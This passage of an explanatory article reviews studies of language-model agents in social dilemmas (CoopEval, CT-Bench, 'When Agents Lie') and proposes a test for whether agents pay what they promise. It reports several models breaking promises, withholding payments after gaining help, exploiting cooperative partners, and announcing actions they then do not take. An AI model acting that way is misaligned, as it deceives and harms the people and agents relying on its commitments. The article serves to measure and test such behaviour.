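Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see its new partner's record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, the mediator's move depended on how many players had delegated to it.

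Contracts took four steps:

1. Each agent proposed a contract, which listed a whole number for every action. A positive number was a payment that a player would receive from the others for taking that action, and a negative number was a payment it would make to them.
2. The agents saw all the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and the program broke ties at random.
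3. Each agent decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.
4. The agents played the game, and the program added the payments to their rewards.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract under which each agent pays the other 2 for cooperating is enough to make cooperation the better choice, whatever the other agent does. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

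The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
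| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but usually kept its money in the public-goods game.

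Contracts did best on average, but much of their lead comes from the public-goods game, where each player plays with two others at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts did no better than mediation, and in the Trust Game, repetition did better than both contracts and mediation.

These figures are payoffs, which don't always measure cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public-goods game, each cooperative move adds a fixed amount to the total, so the figures equal the share of cooperative moves. In the Trust Game, the total is 20 whenever the investor invests, even if the partner then keeps everything. A betrayal shifts points between the players without changing the average, so detecting broken promises requires looking at each player's payoff separately.

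### Why a visible record helped so little

Cooperation fell from 0.59 under repetition to 0.32 or 0.23 under reputation, where partners changed every round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation between rational players, so the gap must come from how the models used the information.

Under the reputation mechanism, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, which would make sense as punishment. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record did little to help an agent. Showing the models more history made results slightly worse, perhaps because they handled long records badly.

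A payer has little to gain by being reliable if recipients treat reliable and unreliable payers much alike. A builder who hopes a public list of kept promises will make payers more reliable should therefore first check that recipients respond to it.

### Simulated selection

Selection in *CoopEval* imitates users who switch to whichever model earns most. The simulation starts with equal shares of the six models, which do not learn as it runs. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current mixture gain share and the others lose it.

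Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and the average payoff fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average payoff rose to almost 1. The weaker models had been lowering the average. For instance, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. In the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial mixture but finished second from last, because its early payoff had depended on partners that later lost share.

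This is encouraging, but only six ready-made agents were available in the simulation. None had been trained to find weaknesses in the mechanisms, and Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

Contracts didn't protect every agent that signed them, either. In the public-goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a payoff of 0.85 under contracts, below the 1 it would have received if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice.

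In *CoopEval*, the program always enforced signed contracts, so the results show what agents can achieve with binding payments, but not whether they would have paid voluntarily.

### Promises that agents can break

Wyse and colleagues' benchmark, CT-Bench, tests voluntary payment. Players move across a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour, none of the other player's, and two green chips for the start and finish squares. A player that reaches the finish scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and nothing otherwise.

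On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only one player needs help.

The players can either swap chips immediately or promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. When a promised payment falls due, the program asks the payer whether to honour it. The earlier figure of 32% broken promises comes from this version. The players can also negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

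- A code contract on squares lists which player pays for which square. After the players agree, a separate language model, the judge, turns their conversation into a structured list, and both have to accept it. The program then makes the payments automatically. A payer that has run out of the right chips scores 0 for the whole game.
- A code contract on points transfers part of a player's 20 points to the other player if the first player finishes.
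- A contract in ordinary language is the negotiation itself. The judge rereads the conversation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.

The pairs' joint rewards, as a share of the maximum, were:

| Contract | With immediate swaps | With promises to pay later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Code, on squares | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Code, on points | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary language | 0.73 | 0.75 |

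The contract on squares added 0.03 when players could swap chips on the spot and 0.12 when they had to rely on promises. Enforcement should help more when players have time to break a promise, so this supports the idea that the contract worked partly by preventing players from withholding what they had promised.

The gain was very uneven across models. These results are for promises to pay later, with each model playing a copy of itself:

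| Model | Promises broken | Joint reward, no contract | Code, on squares | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models account for nearly all of the improvement. Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA Maverick had little room to improve. LLaMA Scout broke half its promises, but the contract didn't help it, so a high rate of broken promises doesn't guarantee that enforcement will raise joint reward. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type, so small differences in the table mean little.

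Contracts can also make players more likely to keep their remaining voluntary promises. On some boards, one player controls both squares next to the goal, so it can secure its own route and then refuse to pay for its partner's last steps. On these boards, such players broke 30% of their promises without a contract and 21% with a contract on points, which can give them a share of the points if their partner finishes.

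### Mixed partners

A model's behaviour towards a copy of itself poorly predicts its behaviour towards other partners. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where each player needs the other.

Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 81 of its 109 promises to Haiku. GPT-4.1 scored 7 to 9 points more per game than Haiku. With code contracts on squares, this gap almost vanished, which suggests that GPT-4.1 had gained by withholding payments. The pair's combined score was also lower under the contract, so enforcement made the outcome fairer but slightly less efficient.

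When GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B, the outcome depended on which model moved first. When Qwen moved first, it used GPT-4.1's payments to reach the goal and then stopped paying. It kept 6 of 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43 and averaged 3.2. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen rejected its offers and GPT-4.1 scored nothing. GPT-4.1 then kept only 6 of its 22 promises. A code contract on squares raised GPT-4.1's average to about 50, whichever model moved first.

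### How disputes over wording can arise

Players using a code contract must settle the terms before play, because both see the final list and have to accept it. In one published negotiation, a player offered a red chip for a blue square and later a red chip for the green goal square. Its partner noticed both mistakes, and they corrected the list before agreeing. If nobody had noticed, the program would have enforced the wrong terms.

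Disagreements about what an ordinary-language contract means come up only when someone makes a move that the contract may or may not cover. A conversation can contain several offers for the same square, and the judge has to work out which one still stands. Among 1,155 moves that the judge approved, Wyse and colleagues found only three errors, all of which involved confusing a square with a nearby one. One was a payment for a square in the first column when the agreement covered only the two squares beside it. This check of approved moves can't catch payments that the judge wrongly refused. CT-Bench also gives players no way to contest a ruling, so it doesn't show how often they would have disagreed with the judge.

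Language contracts seem to have done worse because agents were more likely to treat an incomplete agreement as sufficient when it was in ordinary language than when it was in code, not because of misreading. On the boards where each player needs the other, both players finished in 46% of games with a language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a code contract on squares. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips, so they still had to make further arrangements during play. They proposed only 1.4 of these per game under language contracts, compared with 3.0 under code contracts. When an agent declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as its reason 94% of the time under language contracts and 74% under code contracts.

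### Announced actions

Another set of experiments tests whether models take the actions they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and chose its actual action after hearing all the announcements. Announcements were free and non-binding.

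When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 96.7%, when diners split a bill equally |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in the same effort game | 61.9%, when one player must volunteer to spare the rest a loss |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1%, when fishers share a lake | 98.6%, when a bar is pleasant only if under half the group goes |

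In the games with the highest rates of broken promises, the agent's private plan usually described breaking the promise. Such a plan can help distinguish deliberate withholding from a change of mind, but it is only text that the model produced on request. The prompt also had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested to the model that the two could differ.

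These rates don't measure withheld payments. An agent that announces a cheap meal and then orders an expensive one has misled the others, but it owes them nothing, and none of them has done anything in return for a promised reward. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is even further from a test of payment promises. In its single-round games, nine models departed from announced actions in 56.6% of cases, but the researchers had assigned the announcements.

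The repeated games show why a test should record promises and cooperation separately. In a public-goods game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last. Its average payoff ended at 5.03, close to the 5 that players get when nobody contributes, so the agents had become honest about contributing almost nothing. In the restaurant game, Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements and still earned almost the full cooperative payoff.

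In groups that mixed models, some agents persistently earned less than others. When a single Llama agent played the restaurant game with four Claude agents and announced first, it averaged 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama acting on the others' announcements while they ignored its own. The gap appeared in the first round and remained after ten rounds.

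### Models that also learn from the game

None of these experiments trained the models on the games they played. Researchers have begun to fine-tune language models for social dilemmas, and Tewolde and colleagues cite *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) as an example. Training a payer on its own earnings could bring back the updates that favour withholding payment, so a builder who trains a model after testing it should test it again. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, so the published rates show how much promise-keeping varies but don't predict what a current model will do.

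### A test procedure

The proposed procedure below combines the most useful parts of these experiments. It uses the Escape Room as an example, with a promised payment of 5, which is large enough to tempt the payer to withhold it.

**1. Only the enforcement should change.** Researchers should run the game without payments, then with voluntary payments, then with binding ones. In both payment conditions, the agents should negotiate in the same way and the terms should be recorded in the same structured form. The prompts should differ only in the sentence about whether the program will make the payment automatically. CT-Bench's code contracts differed from its promises in other ways, since the players negotiated the contracts before moving and a payer that ran out of chips lost its whole score.

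**2. Tests should vary the partners.** They should first pair each model with itself and with every other model it might meet, in both roles. They should then change partners every episode, with and without a visible payment record, to see whether recipients respond to the record.

**3. The chance of another episode should vary across the threshold.** If the recipient stops after one missed payment, paying 5 to gain 10 is worthwhile when the chance of another episode is at least 0.5. Comparing chances of 0.3 and 0.8 would therefore show whether the payer takes future dealings into account. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition worked about equally well at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but the threshold in their Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.5, so all three were high enough to favour cooperation. The final episode should also be announced in some runs, since the payer then has no future dealings to protect.

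One test replaces the payer with a script that pays for ten episodes and then stops, and counts how many more times the recipient pulls the lever. If the chance of another episode is 0.8, a real payer does better by continuing to pay only if the recipient stops pulling it within three unpaid episodes. A second script should miss one payment and then resume, to test whether the recipient tolerates an accident. A third should stop paying but keep promising to pay next time, because a language model may respond to the promise instead of the payment record.

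**5. A scripted recipient that always cooperates**, pulling the lever in every episode, shows whether the payer exploits a dependable partner.

**6. Keep separate records.** A single score for cooperation or honesty can hide a broken promise, so the log should contain at least the following:

| Record | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Each promise, with its amount and condition | An agent can keep every promise by promising very little |
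| Whether the recipient met the condition | A payment isn't due if the recipient didn't do its part |
| Whether the payer had enough to pay | Running out of funds is different from choosing to withhold |
| The amount paid and when | Late and partial payments also weaken the incentive |
| The recipient's action | Cooperation can continue for a while without payment |
| Each agent's earnings | A betrayal may leave the total unchanged |

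In half of the runs, the tester can also ask the payer for a private plan, then compare the two halves to see whether asking changes the payer's behaviour.

**7. The test needs enough separate games.** Payments within one game are not independent, because one missed payment can affect the rest of the game, so the tester should use the number of games as the sample size rather than the number of payments. If a payer breaks no promise in 20 games, it could still do so in as many as 14% of games, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 games, that limit falls to about 5%.

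The test prompts should match those the agents will have when deployed, because telling a payer to be selfish or fair may change how much it withholds. If the instructions will come from many users, the test should include the most selfish instructions a user could plausibly give.
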